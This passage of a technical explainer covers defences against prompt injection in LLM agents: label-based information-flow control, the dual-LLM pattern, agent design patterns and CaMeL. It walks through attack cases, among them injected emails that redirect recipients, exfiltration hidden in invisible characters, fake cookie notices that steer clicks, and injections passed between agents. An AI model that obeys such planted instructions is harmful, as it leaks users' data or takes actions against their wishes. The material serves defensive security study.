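The simplest useful label records whether data is trusted or untrusted (its integrity) and whether it is public or secret (its confidentiality). When two pieces of data are combined, Denning's rule gives the result the join of their labels, usually written ⊔ in work on agents. The result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and secret if either is secret. The four possible labels form a lattice. Data labelled trusted and public, at the bottom, may flow anywhere, while data labelled untrusted and secret, at the top, may go only to sinks that accept data that is both.

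A single "secret" value is too crude for an office, where almost every document is secret from somebody. Costa and colleagues therefore also use sets of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only people who may read both may read a text computed from them:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An integrity label can also be a set, made up of the people who may have written the data. The join is then a union, so the combined text could come from any of A, B, C and D. Combining data never adds readers or removes possible authors. Other kinds of label work too, provided they form a lattice. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) give a document's age and a list of people who must approve an action as examples.

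### The agent loop with labels

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, add labels to the ordinary agent loop as the basis of a system called FIDES. The labelled loop works like this:

1. The system message and the user's request enter the history. By default both are trusted and public.
2. The program sends the history to the model. The model's output gets the join of all the labels in the history, plus the label of the tool descriptions.
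3. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get the output's label.
4. Ordinary code compares these labels with the policy. If the call breaks the policy, the loop stops and the tool does not run.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label.
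6. The program adds the result to the history, and the loop returns to step 2.

For a tool f with arguments a₁, ..., aₙ that may read the stored items x₁, ..., xₘ, step 5 is

label(result) = label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(xₘ).

Here label(f) applies to the decision to call f, not to the tool's code. This covers the case where an injection leads an agent to delete a file whose name came from the user. The attacker then controls only the decision to delete the file.

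Most labels enter through tools. A mailbox tool typically returns structured data, and Costa and colleagues attach a metadata field that can label the whole result or any part of it. Ordinary code should write this field and remove any field of the same name that arrives with the data. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to send a message with its own "trusted" label.

Labelling what a tool writes prevents private data from being relabelled as public, a risk that Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *RTBAS*. If one tool may send private messages and another returns sent messages labelled as public, an agent could send a private note to its own user, read it back and treat it as public. Long-term memory creates the same risk over days or weeks. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, stores a label with each saved item and applies it again when a later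 plan retrieves the item.

### Two policies and what each one stops

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 4. The trusted-context policy allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The developer decides which calls are consequential, and would normally include sending mail, making payments and deleting. The permitted-readers policy allows a call to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the data. For an email, the channel's readers are the recipients.

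In the Project X request, an employee wants a summary of recent emails sent to a manager. Suppose the search returns twelve emails. Eleven are from colleagues, and the employee, the manager and the project team may read them. The other is from a stranger and is labelled untrusted and public. After step 6 the history is untrusted, and only the employee, the manager and the team may read it. The table shows how each policy, used alone, would treat some possible calls.

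| Proposed call | Trusted-context policy | Permitted-readers policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send project emails to the attacker | Refused | Refused |
| Send the manager a summary that the attacker has distorted | Refused | Allowed |
| Send the manager an accurate summary | Refused | Allowed |
| Send project emails to an outsider by mistake, with no stranger's email in the history | Allowed | Refused |

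The permitted-readers policy limits what an injection can achieve but does not prevent the injection. An attacker could still make the agent delete a calendar entry, because the deletion sends no data to anyone. The trusted-context policy stops the injection from causing consequential calls, but lets a trusted request send secret data anywhere. Costa and colleagues argue that one can assume such a disclosure is intentional, because no untrusted text influenced it. That assumption is generous, since they also warn that models misread requests. An agent with access to sensitive data needs both policies.

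The permitted-readers policy checks the labels on a call's arguments, but a tool that forwards an email may take only the email's number and look up the text itself. The check must then use the stored email's label, because the number reveals nothing secret. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that a developer can check replies too. The developer should do so if the reply appears in a page that loads images, since an image's address can carry data out. *SPA* applies its policy to everything it displays.

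### One untrusted email blocks everything after it

The table's third row shows the main drawback of this design. The trusted-context policy blocks the accurate summary that the employee asked for, as well as the theft. Later requests are affected too, because joins never remove a restriction. Once the stranger's email is in the history, every later output of the model is untrusted. If the employee next asks the assistant to book a meeting room for Friday, the policy blocks that too, although the email has nothing to do with the room.

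This is over-tainting, which the research literature often calls label creep. It also affects confidentiality. If each email's label lists only its sender and recipients, a dozen emails from different conversations may have only the employee in common, in which case the assistant can't send the summary even to the manager.

An agent could ask the user to approve each blocked call, but Zhong and colleagues warn that people who see constant requests start approving them without thinking. Starting a new conversation clears the label but also discards the history.

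Ordinary programs suffer less from over-tainting because each instruction specifies its inputs. A tracker can determine that `c = a + b` depends only on `a` and `b`. A model call doesn't show which inputs the output depends on, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through LLMs an open problem and accepts that, for now, the output must carry the labels of all the inputs. One way around this is to keep untrusted data in variables whose contents are hidden from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the tool calls. Another is to work out which inputs the model actually needed.

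### Answering again from fewer inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues take the second approach. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a web search returns a trusted page and an untrusted one that both contain the answer. Their program handles this in four steps:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The program picks a less restrictive label, such as "trusted", and sets aside every document that is more restricted than that.
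3. It measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the remaining documents.
4. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents alone. The program returns the new answer with the less restrictive label and discards the old one.

Step 3 uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The perplexity of an n-token answer is (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n), where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token after seeing the documents and the earlier tokens. The program accepts the smaller set of documents if perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

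The security comes entirely from step 4, where the model writes the returned answer without seeing the excluded documents, so their text cannot shape it. An injection might fool the measurement in step 3, but that would only cause a worse answer or a stricter label. The method therefore keeps a deterministic guarantee about the answer's content, provided the documents are labelled correctly. Secrecy has a small gap because the decision to accept the smaller set depends on the documents left out, so someone who sees that a public answer came back may learn a little about the secret ones.

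Testing every subset of n documents would take 2ⁿ trials. The program tests only the possible labels, so with just "trusted" and "untrusted" it needs one test and one rewrite. When labels are sets of readers, there can be many more of them, and the number of trials is still exponential in the worst case.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 models, which are now old. In 20 short conversations where the untrusted document was unnecessary, the program found the better label 17 times with the smaller model and 19 times with the larger. It did less well on news articles, where a better label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions and the program found it for about 57% of those with the smaller model. The researchers also tried asking the model which documents it had used. In the 20 conversations, this worked 45% of the time with the smaller model and 80% with the larger, but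 a model's own account of its sources is not guaranteed to be accurate.

An attacker can still keep the agent blocked by adding distracting text that makes the first answer depend on an untrusted document, because the label then cannot improve. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the search is unnecessary when the required label is known in advance. If the answer will go to a tool that accepts only trusted data, the program can retrieve only trusted documents from the start. A designer should try this first because it takes less computation and has fewer ways to fail.

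### Choosing the inputs before the model acts

Before the model writes its next message, RTBAS, built by Zhong and colleagues, divides the history into labelled regions, and a screener picks the regions that seem relevant to the next step. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions and blanks out every region more restricted than the joined label. The model proposes a tool call from what remains, and ordinary code checks the call against the policy. If the call breaks the policy, RTBAS prompts the user.

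When the employee asks for a meeting room, the screener should find the stranger's email irrelevant. The joined label is then trusted, the program blanks out the email, and the booking can go ahead.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the regions relevant to the agent's next message. The other has the agent's model draft that message, then uses a small open model to measure how strongly the draft depends on each region. A small neural network uses these measurements to classify each region as relevant or not.

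A screener can make mistakes, and an injection can cause them. If it wrongly includes the stranger's email, the label becomes untrusted and the user gets an unnecessary question. If it wrongly leaves out something useful, the model may fail at the task. Neither mistake lets untrusted text influence a call labelled as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues class RTBAS as partly heuristic because it has a model in the loop. That seems harsh, since the model only chooses the label the agent works under and ordinary code enforces it. The guarantee doesn't cover calls that the user confirms, because a user can approve one that breaks the policy.

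Zhong and colleagues tested how well the screeners tracked private data in 37 tasks involving shopping, payments and flights. Asking for confirmation whenever the history held private data led to an unnecessary question in 30% of the tasks. The model-based screener reduced this to 8% and the attention-based one to 16%. The model-based screener identified exactly which kinds of private data a call used about 70% of the time. The attention-based one did so only 57% of the time, about the same as assuming that every call used all the private data.

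Neither RTBAS nor the method of Siddiqui and colleagues helps when a call really does depend on untrusted text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from the web page, so "untrusted" is the correct label and more precise tracking won't change it. Someone must approve the purchase, or the policy must make an exception.

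*GIF* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a measure of influence. It slightly changes the numbers that represent a stretch of input and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. A policy can then intervene only when the influence is large. This could reduce over-tainting considerably, but it gives weaker assurance than rewriting the answer, because the model has still read the text. The effect of small changes to the input also may not predict the effect of very different wording. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes similar graded labels for future research.

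### Reconstructing influence after a run

NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, does not try to block calls. It examines the log of a finished run and reports which untrusted sources influenced which sinks, including when text passed through the agent's memory between sessions. For each sink it looks for evidence in this order:

1. It searches the call's arguments for a random marker that it had added to the source text.
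2. It looks for sequences of characters that the source and the arguments share.
3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the text, so that it can catch a paraphrase.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, because one hostile paragraph can be hard to detect in a long page.
5. If it has still found nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with the source replaced by neutral text.

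The last step is for cases such as an agent forwarding a customer's message to an attacker because an email announced a new "policy". The forwarded message contains none of the email's text, but the agent would not have sent it without that email.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted data influenced a sink. It missed 13 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms are to be expected, because FIDES treats everything in the history as an influence on the next call. The misses are harder to explain, because in the loop that Costa and colleagues describe, the choice of tool inherits the history's label and stored data keeps its label, so the design should cover both hidden influence and memory. The tested version flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks,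 which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses. FIDES's results probably reflect how the researchers connected it to the frameworks more than they reflect its design.

NeuroTaint gives no deterministic guarantee. Its thresholds and final judgement can be wrong, and the model that makes the judgement reads text the attacker may have written. The audit also runs too late to stop a harmful email from being sent. NeuroTaint wasn't tested against attackers who knew how it worked. It is best suited to investigating incidents and finding unlabelled sources.

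### Where the first labels come from

Every guarantee so far assumes that data was labelled correctly when it entered the system. Narisetty and colleagues argue that this labelling belongs to the trusted base, the components that everything else relies on, and that published systems specify it poorly. Zhong and colleagues, for example, leave both the labels and the policy to the developer, and acknowledge that this is a burden.

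Organisations often have usable labels already. Siddiqui and colleagues point to mail servers that mark messages from outside, office software that classifies documents, and search engines that distinguish internal from external results. A developer can label a tool once, in the manifest file that describes it.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* why the agent's model should not decide what is sensitive. In one of their attacks, an outsider lists true and false statements about somebody's private life on a shared page and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves reveal the truth. Their defence, FlowSeal, works out who owns data from email senders, document access lists and contacts. A summary of several records inherits the restrictions on all of them, and ordinary code intercepts every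 call that would write or share data. But when the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model decides whether the text reveals anything protected. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected data gets out unless this model makes a mistake.

Labels can be attached to a whole tool result, a single field or everything from one website. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an email's sender field could be trusted because its format is strict, while the subject and body are untrusted. The format limits what an attacker can write there, but the attacker still chooses the address, and some mail systems accept a forged one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling web text by site, but a hotel's own page may include reviews by strangers. Labelling smaller units can fix this if the tool reliably separates them. It doesn't help the basic loop much, because the loop joins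 all the labels as soon as the result enters the history. Fine labels become useful when the software can keep the untrusted fields away from the model.

Some data will arrive with no label, and published designs handle it differently. Siddiqui and colleagues give it the most restrictive label available. RTBAS treats it as public and trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The restrictive default is much safer. It blocks some legitimate tasks, but a blocked task prompts somebody to add the missing label, whereas under a permissive default the omission goes unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

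Even when all data is labelled, some labels may wrongly assume that a source can be trusted. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) labels tool descriptions and configuration as trusted and outside data as untrusted. Descriptions of third-party tools still need vetting before they are labelled trusted, and digital signatures can help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from a maintainer whose identity has been verified, might justify a less restrictive label. But a signature only shows who supplied the text, and a maintainer may have copied part of it from elsewhere.

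Users may paste untrusted text into a chat, as Willison warned. If the employee pastes in the stranger's email, the injection gets the user's trusted label, and the trusted-context policy will allow any tool call it causes. Zhong and colleagues had this problem in their own tests, where RTBAS did not track a possible injection in text labelled as the user's. They still report stopping every attack that violated their policy, which is accurate because the user's label meant this injection did not violate it.

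A better interface could label pasted text and attachments separately from what the user types, since RTBAS already allows several regions with different labels in one message. But people often paste instructions they want the agent to follow, such as a list of tasks from a colleague, and the agent would have to ask before acting on them. The interface also couldn't detect text that an attacker had persuaded the user to type out.

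## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

In the basic agent loop, the model that chooses the tool calls also reads the mail, so one stranger's email restricts every call after it. In April 2023 Willison proposed giving the two jobs to different models. This arrangement, the dual-LLM pattern, has three parts:

- The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls. It does the planner's work and never reads untrusted text.
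- The quarantined model reads untrusted text, for instance to summarise it. It has no tools and can only return a value. Willison assumes that it may start following an attacker's instructions at any time.
- The controller is ordinary code that runs the tools, calls both models and displays the answer to the user.

Whenever a tool or the quarantined model returns something untrusted, the controller stores it in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then pass the value on without reading it, as a courier delivers a sealed letter. Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email:

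1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to run the quarantined model on the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1".
5. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
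6. The quarantined model returns a summary.
7. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
8. The privileged model asks the controller to display a line of text that ends with `$VAR2`.
9. The controller puts the summary in place of `$VAR2` and displays the line.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the model at step 6 reads it, and that model has no tools. The attacker can change the summary but can't get the mailbox deleted.

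This separation depends on the controller never passing unfiltered text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. The only exception is output that ordinary code can check against a fixed list of categories. Even a summary can repeat an injection, verbatim or reworded, so Willison also warns against chaining prompts, where a program feeds one model's output into the next.

Some designs use the pattern's name without following this rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the privileged model reads the quarantined model's summaries. The quarantined model has instructions to leave out long quotations, untrusted links and anything that looks like an instruction. This may remove many crude attacks, but it relies on that model following its instructions just after reading the attacker's text. Anyone evaluating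 a "dual-LLM" product should ask whether the planner receives variable names or free text.

Google's Chrome browser isolates the model that checks actions instead of the planner. As Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the planner reads web pages and is therefore open to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about each proposed action and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. Parker names the dual-LLM pattern as a partial inspiration. Letting the planner read pages suits a browser, where the next click usually depends on what the page shows, but it gives weaker assurance than the dual-LLM pattern because an injection can still control the planner and the veto depends on a model's judgement. Chrome adds other protections, such as limiting which sites the agent may use and asking the user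 to confirm purchases.

Willison called the dual-LLM pattern "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity is also a security risk. A later feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model, for example in a tool's error message that quotes part of an email, and the separation would then no longer protect the system.

### Hiding only what would raise the label

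A planner that receives only variable names has little information to plan with, even when much of the data is harmless. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, therefore uses the labels described in the previous section to decide which data to hide from the planner.

The notation ℓ ⊑ m means that label m is at least as restrictive as label ℓ. Suppose the conversation history, or context, has label c, and a tool returns a value with label ℓ.

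- If ℓ ⊑ c, then c ⊔ ℓ = c. Reading the value would leave the context's label unchanged, so FIDES adds the value to the history and the planner can read it.
- Otherwise, reading the value would raise the context's label. FIDES stores the value and its label in a new variable, and adds only the variable's name to the history.

When a list or record passes this test, FIDES repeats the test on each item or field inside. The planner might therefore receive an email's date, which the mail server wrote, but only a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the email's text. Costa and colleagues argue that this is as secure as hiding every result, and it gives the planner more information.

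In the Project X example, selective hiding lets the planner read the eleven emails from colleagues but gives it only variable names for the subject and text of the stranger's email. The history stays trusted, so the employee can still book a meeting room afterwards. But the colleagues' emails make the history more confidential. Costa et al. accepted this in their tests, where FIDES hid values only to protect integrity and left confidentiality to the policy check.

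The planner can also open a variable, which raises the context's label to include the variable's. Once the context is untrusted, hiding more untrusted text has no benefit, and under the rule above FIDES stops hiding it.

Variables also make the policy more precise. In the basic loop, the choice of tool and all its arguments share one label. In FIDES, ordinary code fills in each variable just before the call, and the variable keeps its own label. A policy for `send_message(recipient, message)` can then require a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. This policy can allow an accurate summary, which the basic trusted-context policy had to refuse.

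For this to work reliably, the program must distinguish variable names from ordinary text. Costa and colleagues suggest constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model may write at each point and can ensure that the planner names only variables that exist.

### Forwarding three emails and summarising them

Costa and colleagues compare planners on two tasks. In the first, the user asks an assistant to forward the top three emails to someone as a Slack message. In the second, the assistant must summarise the emails and send the summary.

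Both tasks are data independent, which means that a single sequence of tool calls and a final response would work whatever the data turned out to be. More formally, let D be the set of possible datastores, and let S(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the datastore is d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

The comparison uses a simple policy, P\*, under which a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. P\* depends on what the planner had read when it wrote the call, not on the contents of any variables in it.

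| Planner | Forward three emails | Summarise three emails |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reads the emails and copies them into the message; breaks P\* | Reads the emails and writes the summary; breaks P\* |
| Variable-passing | Passes the emails on unread; satisfies P\* | Has to open the variable to write the summary; breaks P\* |
| Variable-passing, with a quarantined model | Passes the emails on unread; satisfies P\* | Passes on a summary it has not read; satisfies P\* |

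Forwarding only involves copying, so no model has to read the emails. A summary needs a model that reads them, and the quarantined model allows this without exposing the planner. The third planner completes the summary task with three calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0)
send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0)
```

These lines are the same for every mailbox, so the planner could write all three before anyone opens an email. In FIDES, the planner still chooses one call at a time, so it can use any results it is allowed to read. CaMeL, a related system, writes the whole plan as a program at the start.

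P\* doesn't guarantee a correct message. An instruction in one of the three emails could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the last call would still satisfy the policy. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments too. But that would also block accurate summaries of untrusted emails, so it suits only tasks where a wrong value would do serious harm.

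### What the attacker can still change

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. Separating the models provides only control-flow integrity.

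A corrupted recipient shows how serious the gap can be. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison describes it as a "new-to-me flaw" in the dual-LLM pattern, which the researchers behind CaMeL had pointed out. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The plan is sound:

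1. Find the notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
3. Have it extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Send the document to the address.

If an attacker can write in the notes, a hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address at step 3. The controller then makes the calls the user wanted, in the right order, but sends the document to the attacker.

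CaMeL counters this by recording where each value came from and checking that record before a call runs. FIDES can likewise require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. But if the notes are untrusted, that policy also blocks the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes. A better plan would look up the address in the user's contacts, so that the notes couldn't redirect the document, although they could still cause Bob to receive the wrong document.

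An attacker can also use the content of a message to steal data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, modelled the dual-LLM pattern in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker. In one example, the plan gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, asks it for a reply and sends that reply to the attacker. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in its reply. Labels prevent the leak because anything computed from private notes is also labelled private, but they block a legitimate reply for the same reason. The legitimate reply depends only on the email, so the plan did not need to supply the notes. A quarantined model should receive only the data it needs to answer its question.

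Having the user review each draft offers limited protection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that a model compromised by an injection could encode stolen data in invisible characters. The draft could also contain another injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

Even text that only the user sees can be dangerous. Willison imagined an attack in which the quarantined model outputs the user's private data encoded as a block of seemingly meaningless letters, with instructions to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. The user sends the data, so the assistant makes no forbidden call. Willison generally distrusts AI filters but thought one might help here, because false alarms are tolerable when a filter only displays warnings.

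Attackers can also influence which branch of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They applied the separation to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and left out policy checks to see what separation achieves alone. Plans for such agents routinely include a step that dismisses any cookie notice. The researchers drew a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen returned its position. The agent clicked there and landed on a site the attacker chose. A policy check is hard to write here because the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on what is on the screen, whereas `send_email` always sends an email.

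*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes separation and information-flow control as complementary, but calls permanently building the dual-LLM split into an agent "a rigid design choice". Many applications can use something simpler.

### Six designs and when to use them

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications, and designing them so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns that enforce this rule, each of which leaves the agent unable to do some tasks.

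| Pattern | What the models may see | What they may trigger | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but no tool results | Actions from a fixed list | Users make a few known kinds of request |
| Plan-then-execute | Only the request while planning; tool results afterwards | Only the calls in the plan | The steps are predictable, and wrong content would do limited harm |
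| Map-reduce | One document for each isolated model; only checked answers for any model that combines them | Isolated models: nothing. Combining step: tools | Many documents need the same judgement |
| Dual LLM | Planner: the request and variable names. Quarantined model: untrusted text | Planner: tools. Quarantined model: nothing | The task needs free text from untrusted sources and several actions |
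| Code-then-execute | Planner: the request. Other models: data the program gives them | The calls in the program | The task also needs loops, conditions or checks on each value |
| Context minimisation | The request at first; later only the results, with the request removed | Calls chosen from the request | The user may be hostile or may paste in hostile text |

The action selector is the easiest to secure. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. Since no tool result returns to the model, an injection in the shop's data can't influence it. But the developer has to anticipate every useful request, and the model can't comment on what an action returned.

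In the plan-then-execute pattern, an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can change what the message says but not who receives it. The protection is much weaker if the plan fixes only the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using one command to find files and another to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The plan should also fix the arguments wherever the request supplies them.

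One proposed design for an agent that answers questions from a database uses generated code, and no model, to process the query results. Text planted in the database then can't inject instructions into a model, but the agent also can't check whether the results answer the question.

The map-reduce pattern, named after a method for splitting large computations across many machines, uses a separate model to read each file. For example, when an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, each of these models answers only whether its file is an invoice. An injection can cause the file containing it to be wrongly included, as a forged invoice could, but it can't affect the decision about any other file. Similarly, a job applicant could exaggerate their own merits in a CV but couldn't use it to make the model ignore the other candidates. The model that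 writes the final email must attach the files without reading them, because otherwise an injection in one of them could influence it.

The dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns are the most flexible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider both suitable for an email and calendar assistant. They expect the assistant to lose little usefulness, because its sequence of actions rarely depends on the contents of untrusted emails. CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern.

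Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before a model writes the answer. Willison (2025), in a commentary on their paper, says he is slightly confused by this pattern and thinks it works only if the query results cannot include any of the customer's text.

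A medical chatbot shows why that condition matters. The chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis. An injection in the patient's message may carry over into the summary, so deleting only the message is not enough. Deleting the summary as well prevents this, but the explanation then cannot respond to anything the patient said.

Software development is the hardest of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, because a coding agent has to learn from documentation written by strangers. In the safest design they offer, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a formal list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. Willison is less sure, and suggests that a function called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance` might still cause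 havoc. The name fits the limit and alludes to a command that deletes files. His doubt seems justified, because a planner that reads attacker-chosen names is still reading untrusted text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise combining patterns. For the Project X request, the plan could take the manager's address from the company directory and have a separate quarantined model summarise each email. Ordinary code could then join the summaries, putting the sender's address above each one. The stranger could still lie to the manager, but only under the stranger's own address, and couldn't alter the summaries of the colleagues' emails. This would take twelve model calls instead of one, and no model would compare the emails or detect contradictions between them.

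## Running the plan as a program with restricted authority

A planner that writes its whole plan before any untrusted data arrives can write it as an ordinary program. Other software can then run the program line by line, track each value and check every tool call. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich introduced in 2025, works this way. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but CaMeL's capabilities are labels on data and grant no authority. Several newer systems use capabilities in Hardy's sense, as tokens that an agent needs in order to act.

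### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL keeps the two models of the dual-LLM pattern and replaces the simple controller with an interpreter, a program that executes other programs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter executes the program and makes all the tool calls.
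3. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter attaches a capability tag to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A computed value inherits the restrictions on everything it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check. This is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision with a reason.

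CaMeL's designers chose Python because models write it well, and their interpreter accepts only part of the language. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on using the system in companies, argues that even this part has awkward features, such as exceptions that change which line runs next, and recommends a purpose-built language instead.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Willison uses a request like this to explain CaMeL. The privileged model might write:

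```python
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow",
           body="A reminder that we are meeting tomorrow.")
```

The email is from an attacker, and a hidden instruction makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. By the third line, the interpreter has these values:

| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? |
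|---|---|---|
| `email` | The mailbox, from an outside sender | No |
| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `email` | No |
| Subject and body | The program, written from the user's request | Yes |

The policy for `send_email` could be very short:

```python
def check_send_email(args):
    if is_trusted(args["to"]):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The address came from an untrusted source.")
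```

The injection has made the quarantined model return the wrong address, but that address still carries the email's tag, so the interpreter blocks the call. It would also block a call using Bob's real address if that came from the same email. Willison suggests that the policy could accept addresses the user already trusts and ask for approval of any others. An attacker could still redirect the reminder to the wrong trusted person.

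The arguments that need protection depend on the tool and the task. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) worked through a similar attack, in which the email tried to turn the reminder into a cancellation. Their policy required a trusted subject and body but accepted an untrusted recipient. This protected the message, but an attacker could still have chosen who received it. That may be acceptable for a reminder, but not for a confidential document.

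The interpreter also uses tags to enforce the permitted-readers policy described earlier. It has to do this while the program runs, because nobody knows in advance who was invited to a meeting or who can open a shared file.

Dividing the work may also help with privacy. Willison points out that the quarantined model has the easier job, so it could be a small model running on the user's computer. The company that provides the privileged model would then receive the user's request but none of the emails.

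### What a fixed program does and does not prevent

Untrusted data can determine which branch of a CaMeL program runs, but can't add a branch. Most programs give an attacker few branches to choose from. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, averaged 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches. Their own plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, which gives an attacker far more choices.

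A badly chosen program can remove the protection entirely. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could control the agent by choosing which tools ran, without adding any branches to the program. CaMeL blocked the attacks when the policies were on, so a fixed program can't replace the policy checks.

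CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, which makes some useful rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that may disconnect a computer only after a human approves, and must eventually close every incident it opens. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a diagram of its possible steps and checks such rules before any tool runs. If a rule fails, the privileged model receives an example of the failure and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT could also check 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies in advance. Most of the other six depended on facts available only during the run.

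CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the first agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applications. That agent got the applications from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into a written instruction to a notification agent. One application contained an injection that survived in the summary. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injection and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an attacker.

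Their repair gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for tagged data, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. In benchmark tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with the repair. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

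### Tags on data and tokens that grant authority

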